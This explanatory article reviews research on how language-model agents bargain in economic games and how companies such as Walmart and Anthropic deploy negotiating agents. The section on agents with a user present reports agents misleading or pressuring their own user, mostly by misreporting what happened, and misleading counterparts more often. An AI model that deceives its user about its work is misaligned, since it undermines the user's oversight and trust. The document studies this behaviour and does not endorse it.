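The language models tended to make offers like the first, giving more chips than they asked for and sometimes losing money on the trade. People usually offered one chip for one. The third offer resembles those of the Bayesian agents, programs written for this game that used each acceptance or refusal to infer how much the other players valued their chips.

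Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% of the largest possible gain. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents both achieved 54–69%, depending on the number of colours, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents achieved 42–45%.

GPT-4o could still do worse than people when trading with them, even though the two had similar totals. As the example shows, the total depends on how many chips reach the players who value them most, while the price only divides the gain. Every group contained only one type of player, so when a GPT-4o agent conceded too much, another GPT-4o agent benefited. The Bayesian agents may also be less successful with people, because these agents accepted any offer that gained them something, while people often refuse lopsided offers.

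Qian and colleagues interpret the one-for-one offers as a norm of fairness. The offers could also come from a simple rule for handling a complicated game, because equal numbers of chips rarely bring equal gains. People reported no more mental effort with four colours than with two, which fits this explanation.

The researchers warn that people who notice that an agent concedes easily may bargain more aggressively, and that repeated dealings with hard-bargaining agents may weaken people's norms of fairness. Both warnings are conjectures, since nobody in the study traded with a machine. The first fits the Trust game results of Karpus and colleagues, where most Americans kept the money after an AI had cooperated. The closest evidence for the second is an experiment in which people cooperated less with a new partner after meeting one that always defected, but that experiment lasted only minutes.

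### Generous and selfish offers

Some models are more generous than people, who typically offer 40–50% of the money in the ultimatum game. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose splits of $10 to $10,000 in this game.

| Model | Average share offered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% |
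| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% |

The models' explanations mostly described rejection as the main danger and generosity as the way to avoid it. That reasoning could justify an equal split, but it hardly justifies Mistral's advice in one case to keep $1 and offer $9. The two most generous models were the smallest of those whose size is public, so they are a poor guide to what a company's AI negotiator would do.

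Some extreme offers may come from the wording of the instructions, which gave the models a sum "to distribute" between two players, then had them fill in one amount to "keep" and another to "distribute". A model that entered the whole sum under "distribute" would look perfectly altruistic. The larger Llama model offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but about 20% when it advised a person.

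Selfish advice can earn people less than generous advice. If people reject any offer below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, someone who followed GPT-5 mini's advice against another person would miss out on about 92% of the money they could have earned, compared with about 31% if they followed the DeepSeek model's advice. GPT-5 mini often reasoned that a rational player accepts any positive amount.

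### Free-riding and defection

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. The instructions included no goal.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
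|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason tend to become free-riders. This describes the two o1 models well, but o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned more. The difference between the models may therefore come from something else in their training.

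In a newer test, models without reasoning were selfish too. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points in four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When they played only once, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller Qwen model almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, though it free-rode in about 80% of its public goods decisions.

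The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile. The table shows the share of the possible gain from full cooperation that the models achieved, averaged over the four games.

| Added rule | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of past play | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can play for both sides | 70% |
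| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

A contract is one example of such a rule. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players agree that a lone defector must give the other player 2 points, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 2, whatever the other player does, so a selfish player cooperates.

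Records of past play helped much less, although in theory they can also sustain cooperation. This makes reputation a doubtful safeguard for agents that meet each partner only once, at least when all the players are language models. The models' explanations often mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions.

### Why the results differ

Instructions explain part of the difference. GPT-4o contributed 69% of its tokens in a game where it had no stated goal, but usually free-rode in another where it was told to maximize its points. The two games also had different rules, so the instructions may not account for the whole change. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, describing the agent's character was enough to make GPT-4 play selfishly, cooperatively or fairly.

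A model's behavior also depends on the game. GPT-5.2 defected in *CoopEval*'s one-shot dilemmas but nearly always began by cooperating in the repeated games that Anwar and Georgalos ran with people, where cooperation could benefit the model. Similarly, a selfish player has reason to make a decent offer in the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject it, but no reason to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. These differences between games explain much of the apparent conflict between findings that models are generous and findings that they are selfish, although offers well above half remain hard to explain.

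Models given the same question still behave differently, as their offers in the ultimatum game show. Whichever model a company uses, it will probably tell its agent to seek a good deal, as Tewolde and colleagues did. But companies also sign contracts and deal with the same people repeatedly, and these models cooperated more under those conditions.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

An agent's style matters less if its user overrules it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play the chip game three times, with a different kind of help each time:

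- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change.
- A coach commented on a move the player had drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

The adviser, delegate and coach all used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players decided each turn whether to use the help, and other players could not see whether they had. When asked which they would choose in future, 44% picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them.

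People liked the adviser best, but only access to the delegate seemed to raise the group's gains. Groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the possible gain. Groups with access to the delegate did 8.4 percentage points better, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. The delegate's benefit was no longer significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The comparison was also not randomized, because the groups without AI came from a previous experiment.

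Zhu and colleagues attribute the adviser's and coach's poor results to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, and only about 30% revised their own offers after hearing from the coach. But the filter explains little of the gap between the adviser and the delegate. Adviser games had almost as many accepted offers made with AI help as delegate games (158 and 160), and these offers created almost as much value ($3.20 and $3.29 each). Nearly 90% of the difference in total value came from offers that people made without AI. There were more of these offers in delegate games, and they were more valuable.

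Imitation of the delegates probably doesn't explain those better offers, because people in adviser games saw about as many successful AI offers and did not improve in the same way. The best bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves when the alternative was to hand over the whole move. This selection could also explain why people who never used the delegate for an offer gained 21.6% more than people in the earlier groups, although the difference was not significant after correction. There was no sign that the delegates exploited these people.

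### When the user is present

Users can also change how an agent bargains by staying involved. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between agents, using seven games and eight models. In some of them, one agent could consult its user, who had to approve the final deal. Another language model played the user, so the results may not hold with real people.

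Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. They conceded in smaller steps, and they presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.4% of negotiations, compared with 2.9% for agents without a user. They gained most when haggling over a single price or sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They showed no clear gain in two games where both sides could benefit by trading items they valued differently. Having a user thus seems to have made agents tougher, but no better at finding deals that suited everyone.

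Agents with a user also misled the other side or made improper offers more often than agents without one (5.5% of negotiations compared with 2.6%). They misled or wrongly pressured their own user in 14.3% of negotiations, most often by misreporting what had happened. This rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of this misconduct was associated with higher earnings.

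When the user replied to everything with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared, but agents still misled or pressured the user in 8.6% of negotiations. Pan and colleagues conclude that a user's mere presence causes much of the misconduct. Because an agent without a user has no user to mislead, the smaller rise in misconduct towards the other side, from 2.6% to 3.7%, is stronger evidence for this.

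### Negotiating agents in actual use

Walmart has used a chatbot to negotiate with human suppliers for several years. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, describes the problem the company wanted to solve. About a fifth of its more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiating, because hiring buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it gained.

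In Walmart's first trial, the chatbot reached agreements with 64% of the 100 suppliers invited, taking 11 days on average. ProcureCon Supply Chain, citing the Harvard Business Review, reports that Walmart saved 1.5% and gained an average of 35 more days to pay. For a supplier that borrows at 8% a year, the extra 35 days cost about 0.8% of the bill, so the delay could cost it about half as much as the discount.

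ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* gives later figures of a 68% agreement rate and 3% savings. Walmart sets precise limits on what the chatbot may concede, so a supplier can push it only to those limits. The chip-trading models, by contrast, sometimes offered trades that lost them money.

Companies give their AI negotiators different amounts of authority. At Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement, while Walmart's system settles terms for restocking some low-margin goods without human approval, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. Pactum, which makes Walmart's chatbot, lists more than 50 large companies as customers and reports over 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell.

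In *Project Deal* (2026), a trial run by the AI company Anthropic, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of 28 people who had Opus in one market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking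 prices of the people who gave them.

### What the other side does next

People who cannot tell that they got a poor deal are unlikely to respond by bargaining harder. But no published study seems to have measured whether negotiating with a deployed agent changes how people treat the next human they negotiate with. Anthropic asked participants about satisfaction and fairness, but did not test how they bargained afterwards.

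Reports on suppliers mostly describe their opinions. About 75% of Walmart's suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. They may have found it convenient or easier to bargain with. *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a teaching case from Thunderbird School of Global Management, mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships, which a preference survey could miss.

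At Maersk, prices improved as the system negotiated repeatedly with the same supplier, but it is unclear whether the system learned to bargain better or suppliers learned to concede. A large buyer could run a more useful test by randomly assigning suppliers to negotiate one contract with either a chatbot or a person, then having human buyers negotiate the next contract with all of them.
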